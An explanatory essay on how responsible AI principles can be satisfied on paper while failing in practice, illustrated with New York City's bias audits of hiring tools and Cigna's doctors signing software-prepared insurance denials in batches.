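# Whether responsible AI principles can be met in form while failing in substance

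## What responsible AI principles ask for, and what it means to meet them on paper

Responsible AI principles are general aims for artificial intelligence systems, usually fairness, transparency, human oversight, safety, privacy and accountability. Governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of sets of these principles. Organisations that build or use AI often adopt a set, then produce documents, test results and sign-offs to show that they follow it.

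It seems possible for all of that material to be in order while the system, once in use, still does what the principles exist to prevent. We need evidence to tell how this happens and whether assessing all the principles together would stop it. Most of the evidence comes from six cases: New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, doctors' review of automated insurance denials, the published commitments of frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general models), the conformity assessment in the EU AI Act, Amsterdam's welfare-screening algorithm, and a system for emergency calls in Copenhagen. A few terms make these cases easier to compare, and the easiest way to explain the terms is to start from the principles themselves.

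### Two sets of principles

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles, which cover human well-being, human rights (with fairness and privacy), transparency, safety, and accountability. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024, adding, among other changes, that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best. It has still been influential, and the OECD lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those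 that use its definition of an AI system in their rules and guidance.

The other set comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission set up in 2018. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) sets out the group's seven requirements, which followed a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments on a draft. The two sets cover mostly the same concerns but group them differently.

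| Aim | OECD principle | High-Level Expert Group on AI requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Part of "rule of law, human rights and democratic values" | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Privacy | Part of the same principle | Privacy and data governance |
| Human oversight | A safeguard under the same principle | Human agency and oversight |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
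| Safety | Robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Wider benefit | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Societal and environmental well-being |

Many other bodies had arrived at a similar list. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed 84 guidelines in 2019 and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, the avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. Dignum (2022), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, cites that survey and cautions that although organisations agree that such principles matter, they interpret and apply them in very different ways.

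The wording of responsible AI principles makes it possible to meet them in form while failing in substance. Under the OECD's transparency principle, developers and users of AI should explain what led to a decision "where feasible and useful", and most of the other duties include a qualifier about context or the state of the art. A text meant to cover both chatbots and tumour detectors probably needs such qualifiers. But someone then has to decide what a principle requires of a particular system, and whether the system meets it in substance depends a good deal on how they decide.

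### From a principle to a log of signatures

Suppose a bank buys a program that scores loan applications and recommends which ones to refuse. The company that built the program is the *provider*, and the bank, which uses it on people, is the *deployer*. The bank has adopted a principle of human oversight, which its compliance staff turn into a requirement that a human oversee decisions. They can't inspect oversight directly, so they choose an *indicator*, something observable that they will take as evidence that the bank meets the principle. Their indicator is a named reviewer's signature on each file. The evidence is then a log of signatures, and at the end of the year the log is complete.

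Meaning can be lost at every step in this chain, starting with the step from principle to requirement. There are several reasons to want a person involved in lending. A person might notice that the program has misread a payslip, a refused applicant needs somebody to argue with, and someone at the bank should answer for the refusal. The requirement that "a human oversees decisions" preserves the last reason reasonably well but doesn't ensure the other two are met. It also doesn't specify what role the human has. The Expert Group distinguishes a human in the loop, who can intervene in every decision; a human on the loop, who can intervene in the design and monitors the system as it runs; and a human in command, who decides when and whether to use the system. The bank could reasonably call any of these oversight.

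Dignum describes this kind of translation as part of a method called Design for Values. Designers turn an abstract value into concrete norms comprehensive enough that "fulfilling the norm will be considered as adhering to the value". Meeting the norms therefore satisfies the value only if they are comprehensive enough, which in her account requires careful attention to the context. A bank that copies its oversight rule from another bank's policy has not examined its own context.

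More of the principle is lost when a requirement for oversight is measured by an indicator such as a reviewer's signature. Oversight is largely mental work, in which the reviewer reads the file, forms a view and is willing to disagree with the score. A signature accompanies this work if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to overrule the program. A reviewer with 240 files in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, but will still sign them all. Once managers count signatures, staff have a reason to sign every file whether or not they have read it.

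The step from the indicator to the evidence also loses something, though less. The log records only a name and a time for each file, so an assessor cannot tell from it whether the reviewer opened the file or approved fifty at once. It also leaves out people whom the program turned away on the bank's website before a file existed.

The bank could keep a better log that records how often reviewers overrule the program, but even this number would be ambiguous. If reviewers never overrule the program, it may be very good, or the reviewers may not be checking its decisions. To find out which, someone would have to decide a sample of refused applications again without seeing the score, and count how many refusals were wrong. Few compliance files contain such a test, because it isn't required.

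Meeting a principle often involves more than one organisation. The provider can show that its program has a review screen with an override button, and the bank can show that it has staffed the screen, but neither has checked whether the two together catch mistakes. Ruster's review of the research literature, *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), lists modularity, the division of AI work into separate parts along a supply chain, as one of four common barriers to responsible practice.

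The Expert Group built a real chain of this kind. Its guidelines came with a draft checklist, which organisations tried out in the second half of 2019. The final version is the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). In the section on human oversight, the assessing team ticks which form of oversight applies, then answers questions such as whether the overseers have had specific training and whether there is a "stop button" or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. Elsewhere, a question about the system's effects is often followed by one about the organisation's procedures. For example, the team considers whether people could come to rely on the system too much, then whether it has put procedures in place to guard against this. The first question is hard to answer, but almost any organisation can arrange to answer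 yes to the second.

The Expert Group offered the list as a prompt for reflection, not a test to pass. It recommended that a mixed team fill the list in, and its members stated that they do not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. The format may still work against this intention, because most of the list's oversight questions are yes/no questions. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, looked at how aerospace engineers use checklists and advised against yes/no questions because they make box-ticking more likely. They suggested that designers instead describe how they assess ethical risk.

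A principle is *met in form* when every required indicator is present and in order. It is *met in substance* when the deployed system achieves what the principle is for, among the people it affects. The bank with the complete log has met its oversight principle in form. Whether it has also done so in substance depends on things like how many applicants it wrongly refuses and whether they can get the decision changed. A small lender can also do well in substance but badly in form, for example if its manager reads every application closely but signs nothing.

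This distinction has two lasting difficulties. First, judging substance still depends on evidence, though it is evidence about what happened to people rather than about what the organisation did. Second, people can disagree about what a principle is for. This is particularly true of fairness, where people who agree on all the facts about a system may still disagree about whether it treats everyone fairly. Anyone who claims that a system fails in substance therefore has to state which purpose it fails to serve.

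### Two gaps, and why neither needs bad faith

Sociologists studied the gap between official structure and actual work long before anyone wrote AI principles. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and procedures because the society around them regards these as the proper way to operate, and much less because the work requires them. They called the underlying rules "myths", meaning that people take them for granted whatever their effect on results. An organisation that follows the rules gains legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the procedures do any immediate good.

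This creates a problem inside the organisation, because general rules may not suit the particular work. A curriculum mandated by government, for instance, may not suit the students in the room. Rules from different sources also contradict one another. Close inspection would expose these problems, so organisations loosen the tie between their formal structure and their activity, which Meyer and Rowan called *decoupling*, and turn inspection into a ceremony. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates. Accrediting agencies, boards and government offices also go along with this by accepting credentials at face value.

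A company's AI ethics board seems to fit this description, but the article may offer only limited support for the comparison. It is a work of theory that offers six propositions and some ideas for testing them, and many of its examples come from schools and hospitals. Meyer and Rowan also took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. Even if a company adopted a practice for the sake of legitimacy, the practice may still work.

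Decoupling in this original sense is a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that attention to this gap had hidden another one, which they thought was now both more common and more consequential. As outside pressure for accountability grows, organisations increasingly do carry out their policies. What may be missing is any clear connection between the policies and the goals. This gives two terms:

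- In a *policy-practice gap*, the organisation does not do what its policy says.
- In a *means-ends gap*, the organisation does what its policy says, but this does not achieve the aim.

At the bank, a policy-practice gap would mean that reviewers leave half the files unsigned, or that an assistant signs in their name. A means-ends gap would mean that every reviewer opens and signs every file as instructed, and the wrong refusals still go out. An auditor who compares the bank's conduct with its policy has a good chance of finding the unsigned files, but could miss the wrong refusals for years because the reviewers followed the policy.

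The boundary between the two gaps depends on the policy's wording. If the bank's rule is "review and sign", a reviewer who signs without reading breaks it, and the gap is between policy and practice. If the rule is just "sign", the same reviewer complies, and the fault lies in the rule. An organisation can therefore turn a failure of practice into a failure of policy by asking less of its staff, with no change for the applicants.

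Bromley and Powell expected that where there is a means-ends gap and nobody can see clearly how means lead to ends, organisations that try to monitor the work would grow more complicated internally, reform themselves perpetually, and often divert resources from their core goals. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a later paper on corporate social responsibility, argues that researchers should move on from whether companies implement their activities to how those activities affect the environment and society. The same shift makes sense for AI, but it makes the research harder, because a log of signatures is much easier to obtain than a count of wrong refusals.

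The popular name for this is *ethics washing*, on the model of "greenwashing". The term suggests a company that publishes principles to look responsible, with no intention of changing much. Ruster uses it more broadly, for any decoupling of principles from practice, and traces the pattern back to before AI. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran studied the Fortune 1000 companies of 1994 and found that most had taken the easy step of adopting an ethics policy or code, but that they varied widely in how far they put these into practice. Ruster sees a similar pattern in a 2024 study of large global firms, in which extensive implementation of responsible AI was still rare.

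Some of this is surely cynical, but either gap can arise without cynicism. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside the firms. Companies under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the result was sometimes intended and sometimes grew out of many separate responses without anyone having planned it. The study concerns corporate policy, not AI specifically, though large AI deployers are often multinationals too. The means-ends gap is what one would expect when conscientious people follow a rule that does not work. Meyer and Rowan went further, arguing that the confidence people show in such arrangements is "in no way fraudulent" and may be what gets them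 to put in their best effort.

If the bank's staff are sincere, interviewing them about their commitment to oversight will not uncover the problem, and replacing them with more ethical staff will not solve it.

*Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game* argues that policymakers often promote a practice on the silent understanding that organisations will adopt it only ceremonially, whereas decoupling theory normally assumes that policymakers mean what they say. Where this is so, an organisation that meets a principle in form has done all that those in authority expected, even though the person wrongly refused a loan is no better off.

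### What a "holistic" assessment could be

A natural response to these failures is to ask assessors to judge the system as a whole, rather than one principle or one document. The OECD states that its principles are "complementary and should be considered as a whole". Many people would call such an assessment holistic, but the word covers at least three different activities, and an argument for one is not automatically an argument for the others.

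The simplest safeguard is coverage, which means examining every principle. The Expert Group's list does this with its seven headings. Coverage guards against an organisation publishing a fairness test while saying nothing about privacy. It does little about weak indicators, because an organisation can satisfy a weak indicator under each of the seven headings.

An assessor might also look at how the principles affect one another. If the bank deletes all data on applicants' ethnic origin to protect their privacy, it can no longer compare refusal rates between ethnic groups, which makes unfairness harder to detect. The result may be *partial compliance*, where an organisation meets some principles but neglects others, or undermines them in its effort to meet the first. Separate checklists are badly suited to finding this. In Meyer and Rowan's theory, organisations cope with contradictory rules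 by keeping the parts that respond to each rule separate, and a form with one section per principle can have the same effect.

The most demanding version examines the whole system in its setting: the program, the reviewers and how the bank pays them, the applicants and what they know about appealing, and whether the bank should use such a program at all. Dignum argues that responsibility belongs to the people and organisations around an AI system, not to the system itself. She includes their decision to use AI in a given context, under the heading "the question zero". The Expert Group also allows for this, since its human in command may decide not to use a system. But a checklist that starts from a system somebody has already chosen to build does not naturally lead people to ask whether it should be used.

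An *assessment across all principles* is a single judgement of a system against the whole set (coverage), including how the principles affect one another (interaction). It may or may not cover the setting. It is best to review the cases before judging whether any of these activities would have prevented an actual failure.

People who work on these problems disagree about what to conclude from them. Some think principles are mostly reputation management, and the history of corporate ethics codes gives this view some support. Others think paperwork, for all its faults, is how practice improves. Raji and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google when they wrote, make this case for audits that a company's own staff carry out before a product launches, with documents produced at each stage. They cite two industries where auditable procedures have accompanied dramatic gains in safety: commercial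 aviation, which has about one accident per two million flights, and medical devices, whose makers must keep a full record of the design process. A third group thinks the remedy is broader assessment, in one or more of the senses above. A fourth favors independent checks of outcomes. An *independent audit*, in the strict sense, is done by someone whom the audited party does not control and cannot deny access. Access is an obstacle because, as Raji and colleagues note, outside auditors can typically see only a model's outputs, not its training data or inner workings.

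A person could hold two or three of these views together. Much of the disagreement is about how closely the indicators follow the outcomes. If banks with complete logs wrongly refuse fewer people, the logs are worth having, even at a bank that keeps them only for show. If those banks wrongly refuse just as many people, better motives and longer checklists will not help much, and somebody has to count the wrongful refusals.

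## Fairness as a published number: New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York City as the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, employers that screen applicants with certain kinds of software have had to publish figures on how often it favours people of each sex and race. These figures seem a better indicator of fairness than the bank's log of signatures was of oversight, because they describe what happened to applicants, while the log described only what reviewers did. New York is therefore a useful test of whether measuring outcomes is enough to prevent a principle from being met in form but not in substance.

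### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the City Council passed that November, bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" on a candidate unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish on its website a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool, and must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Fines go up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

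An employer can meet its duty to notify with a general statement on its careers page. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially" in a 2023 rule. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources. An employer that shortlists people by weighting a software score and a recruiter's rating equally therefore appears to be outside the law, but is covered if it raises the score's weight to 51%. The law applies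 to early screening as well as final decisions, but not to software that searches for people who have not yet applied.

The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. The city does not approve auditors, and a vendor may commission an audit of its own product. The law also gives auditors no right to access data or the tool's inner workings, so the audits are not independent in the strict sense.

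### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who move forward. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Auditors must calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

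The figure 0.8 matters in American employment law because of the *four-fifths rule*, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means that a practice disadvantages a group even if everyone faces the same test. The women in the example are exactly at this threshold, and if one fewer had been selected, their ratio would be 0.78. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace civil rights laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, and a tool with a higher ratio may still be unlawful.

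Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results, so an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.3 has complied as fully as one whose audit shows 1.0. In one of the worked examples in the city's rule, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The city offers this as a model of a proper audit, and the rule does not require the employer to change or drop the tool.

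Other laws still prohibit discrimination. The department checks that the audit and notices exist, but it refers complaints about discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, so the commission deals with any discrimination that might show up in the audit's numbers.

Even an accurate impact ratio measures only one narrow aspect of a hiring tool. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. The bias audit does not test this. A program that chose applicants by coin toss would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample, but it would reject good candidates from every group. Equal selection rates are also only one of several competing definitions of fairness, and the audit need not cover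 age, disability or pregnancy.

The city's formula can also miss disparities in tools that score applicants. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants and compares those shares, but employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. An auditor could follow the formula exactly and miss this disparity. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities at all points in the distribution of scores.

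### What employers published

Gerchick, of the American Civil Liberties Union, and five colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

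Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined.

An audit contains many ratios, some for tiny groups, so one is quite likely to be low by chance. We therefore can't conclude that about half of the tools discriminate. In the city's other worked example, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If one more advanced, the ratio would be 0.90. In an earlier and smaller collection, Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because the first counts audits with any low ratio and the second counts individual ratios.

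The larger problem is that the ratios may not describe the tools at all. Under the law, auditors should use *historical data*, meaning data from real use of the tool on applicants. If there is too little for a statistically significant result, they may use *test data*, and the department sets no requirements for its contents. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In some, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so such a test gives roughly equal rates for every group, whatever the real tool does. In another report, every group had the same selection rate.

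Historical data can mislead too, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Here is an invented example of what pooling can hide:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
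| Both, pooled | 550 of 1,100 | 520 of 1,100 | 0.95 |

Both employers could publish the 0.95. Applicants to the small employer would have no way to learn that women there advance at less than half the rate of men. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit included. They also found reports with identical results on different employers' websites. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling, which is legal, may explain this, but the reports did not make the reason clear.

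Some companies nevertheless described their results in sweeping terms. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from any bias, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as "passed" in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

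### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Missing demographic data was the most widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some of the applicants the tool had assessed, and in several audits it was unknown for well over half of them. Applicants can keep these details private, and the city does not let auditors infer them. Auditors must exclude applicants with missing data from the calculation and report how many they excluded.

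Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much these people could matter. Suppose *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them advanced, and *x* further applicants are of unknown group. At one extreme, all *x* belong to the group and none advanced. At the other, all *x* belong to it and all of them advanced. The group's true selection rate must therefore satisfy:

*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

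Dividing both ends of the selection-rate range by the top group's rate, which the researchers hold fixed, gives a range for the impact ratio. In the example where 40 of 100 women advanced and the men's rate was 0.5, adding 50 applicants of unknown sex puts the women's selection rate between 40/150, or about 0.27, and 90/150, or 0.6. The published ratio is 0.8, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.53, a serious disadvantage for women, to 1.2, which would mean they do better than men.

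The same calculation can be applied to the city's own worked example of a résumé-screening tool. Black applicants in that example have a ratio of 0.84, but according to a note, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If race was unknown for all 250, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.51 to 1.27.

Among the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme assumption, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 25 of the 50 missing applicants would then be women, and the range would narrow to between 0.64 and 1.04.

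Both percentages count the ratios whose *lowest* possible value is under 0.8, including any already under 0.8 when published. They don't estimate how many tools discriminate, but they do show that many of the reassuring ratios are compatible with a disparity that would normally call for investigation.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report how often applicants of unknown group advance, which the law doesn't require. Suppose 20 of the 50 unknown applicants advanced. In the worst case for women, those 20 are all men and the 30 who were rejected are all women. With the men's rate held at 0.5, the women's rate is then 40/130 and their ratio is 0.62. In the best case, the 20 are women and the 30 are men, so the women's rate is 60/120 and their ratio is 1.0. The extra figure narrows the range from 0.53–1.2 to 0.62–1.0 without requiring applicants to disclose anything more about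 themselves.

### Employers that publish nothing

All of this concerns the employers that published an audit, and most did not. In the study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The researchers argue that outsiders cannot know whether the other 95% broke the law. Each employer decides whether its tool meets the definition, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover it. It might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find, or carried one out, disliked the results and kept them private.

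Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. The term describes what the public knows rather than what the employer has done, so researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that fail to comply. Two employers using identical software can also have different legal duties if one gives the score more weight. An employer can therefore leave the law's scope by changing how it describes or weighs its criteria, even if it still rejects the same people.

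Employers with bad results have a strong reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and an audit with a low ratio could help the plaintiff. The researchers suggest that employers' discretion may explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8. If so, the published audits overrepresent good results, and the 53% figure may understate how common low ratios are among tools in use.

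### How the city enforced it

An agency with powers of investigation could determine which employers broke the law by publishing no audit and which had no duty to publish one. In June 2025 the department's commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. She also said that it had received few complaints, and described its approach as "education-first" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

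The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of this work in December 2025, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's account of the review, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. They also made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

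*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, data and methods, and public posting. It also reports that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and carried out the HireVue audits with identical results, so they have an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

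The 17 are potential violations that the department has not confirmed. But the 32 companies were a favourable group, because they came from lists that the ACLU and Cornell researchers had made of employers with published audits. The comparison therefore does not cover employers that had published no audit.

In its reply, the department cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Given null compliance, such evidence would have been surprising. The department relied mainly on complaints, and an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that a tool was used. Complaints that are made may not reach the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or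 to investigate all 17 potential violations.

The sources disagree about whether the city could have done more. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found that the law permits proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it.

### What changed in 2026

Claims that the city changed the rule on hiring tools in June 2026 appear to be mistaken. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued final rules that month, but they were on sick leave, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green reported. In August, the department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still referred employers to Local Law 144 of 2021, the rule and the FAQ, and still listed July 2023 as the date when enforcement "will begin". Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed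 regulation of AI in employment that month and singled out the Comptroller's audit as the development concerning New York City's law. A new city law, *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. It takes its definition of the tools from Local Law 144, which it does not amend.

The department itself has changed more. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The department's new proposals on junk fees and customer-service chatbots do not change the hiring rule, and it is not yet clear whether the department will use its new capacity on hiring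 tools.

The federal standards behind the audits may disappear. According to a July 2026 summary by the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, with effect from January 2027. It also planned to rescind the report from which New York's rule takes its categories of race and sex. The impact ratio would still be easy to calculate, but employers would have less reason to worry about a low one. New York has moved the other way. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes amendments that make employers liable for an AI tool's discriminatory impact unless they can show, among other things, that the tool is related to the job. This liability is closer to a duty to act on bad results, which Local Law 144 does not impose.

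### Breaches, and faults that the law allows

A stricter department could correct only some of the faults in these audits, because many of them comply with the law.

| Fault | Position under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Using a covered tool with no audit in the past year | Breach |
| Leaving out the date on which the employer began using the tool | Breach |
| Comparing groups with one that does not have the highest rate | Probably a breach, though auditors interpret the definition differently |
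| Giving the score no more weight than other criteria, so that no audit is needed | Allowed |
| Using random numbers as test data when real data is scarce | No rule against it |
| Publishing pooled results that hide the employer's own | Allowed if the employer contributed data or is new to the tool |
| Lacking race or sex data for most applicants | Allowed if the summary gives the number |
| Continuing to use a tool with a very low ratio | Allowed, though it may break discrimination law |

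Some of these breaches, which are policy-practice gaps, are common. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, and 54% contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that still uses a tool needs a new audit every year.

The faults that the law allows are means-ends gaps. The researchers judged that only a small subset of the problems they identified came from breaking the rules. An employer could hire an independent auditor every year, publish every required figure and notify every candidate, and its applicants would still not know whether its use of the tool was fair. More inspectors would not change this, because the employer would already be complying with the law.

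The best defence of the law is that it made this criticism possible. Before 2023 the public had no comparable data on commercial hiring tools, and employers still don't have to publish such figures for their human recruiters. Because the law made employers publish tables, an outside team could recalculate the ratios, notice the duplicates and show what the missing data might conceal. The Comptroller's staff could check the department's work partly because researchers had already listed the employers that published. This gives the law some value as a first attempt at regulation, and several of its flaws look easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues propose a central public collection of audits, a standard format and a clear statement of whose data each audit includes.

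The defence is weaker on the law's purpose. As Wright and colleagues reconstruct it, job seekers were meant to use the published audits to decide where to apply, which would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools. The students found the audits hard to locate and of limited use to an ordinary applicant. The researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor. To find out, someone would have to compare applicants' results before and after the audits began, at each employer's real cut-off, and include the employers that have published nothing.

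## Human oversight as a signature: doctors' review of automated insurance denials

Cigna, a large American health insurer, has run a process much like that of the invented bank with the complete log of signatures. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation produced with another news organisation, The Capitol Forum. Using internal documents and interviews with former employees, the investigation described how Cigna's doctors signed hundreds of thousands of denials that software had prepared.

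### How Cigna's doctors signed refusals

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Insurers employ doctors, called medical directors, to do this. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and apply their own expertise.

Cigna's process, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), starts after treatment, when the patient's doctor sends a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took only 10 seconds to sign 50.

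The documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The bank's reviewers had two minutes per file, a hundred times as long. One director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

One of the refused claims came from Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it, but Cigna wrote that the test had not been medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and overturned the decision.

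PxDx is a rule-based matching system. It does not learn from data or make predictions, and most people would not call it AI. It is still relevant to AI oversight because the doctor has the same task of accepting or rejecting a decision proposed by a machine. PxDx should be one of the easier systems to oversee, since a reviewer can see exactly why it flagged a claim. Machine-learning systems often give no such reason, and they are now common in the industry. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning.

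### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting biased and inaccurate. Its press release, *Cigna Healthcare Affirms its Approach to Expediting Physician Payments* (2023), described PxDx as software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payments to doctors. Its longer statement, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, makes a fairly strong case. Cigna uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, that it covers only for specific diagnoses. For vitamin D tests alone, it accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes. The software pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and the refusals amount to less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.

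The company also argues that a refusal has small consequences, because the patient has already had the treatment and a doctor in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for what Cigna won't pay. The doctor can correct the code and resubmit the claim, or appeal. Cigna says that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, uses a similar process, that savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans, and that its directors have no incentive to refuse claims.

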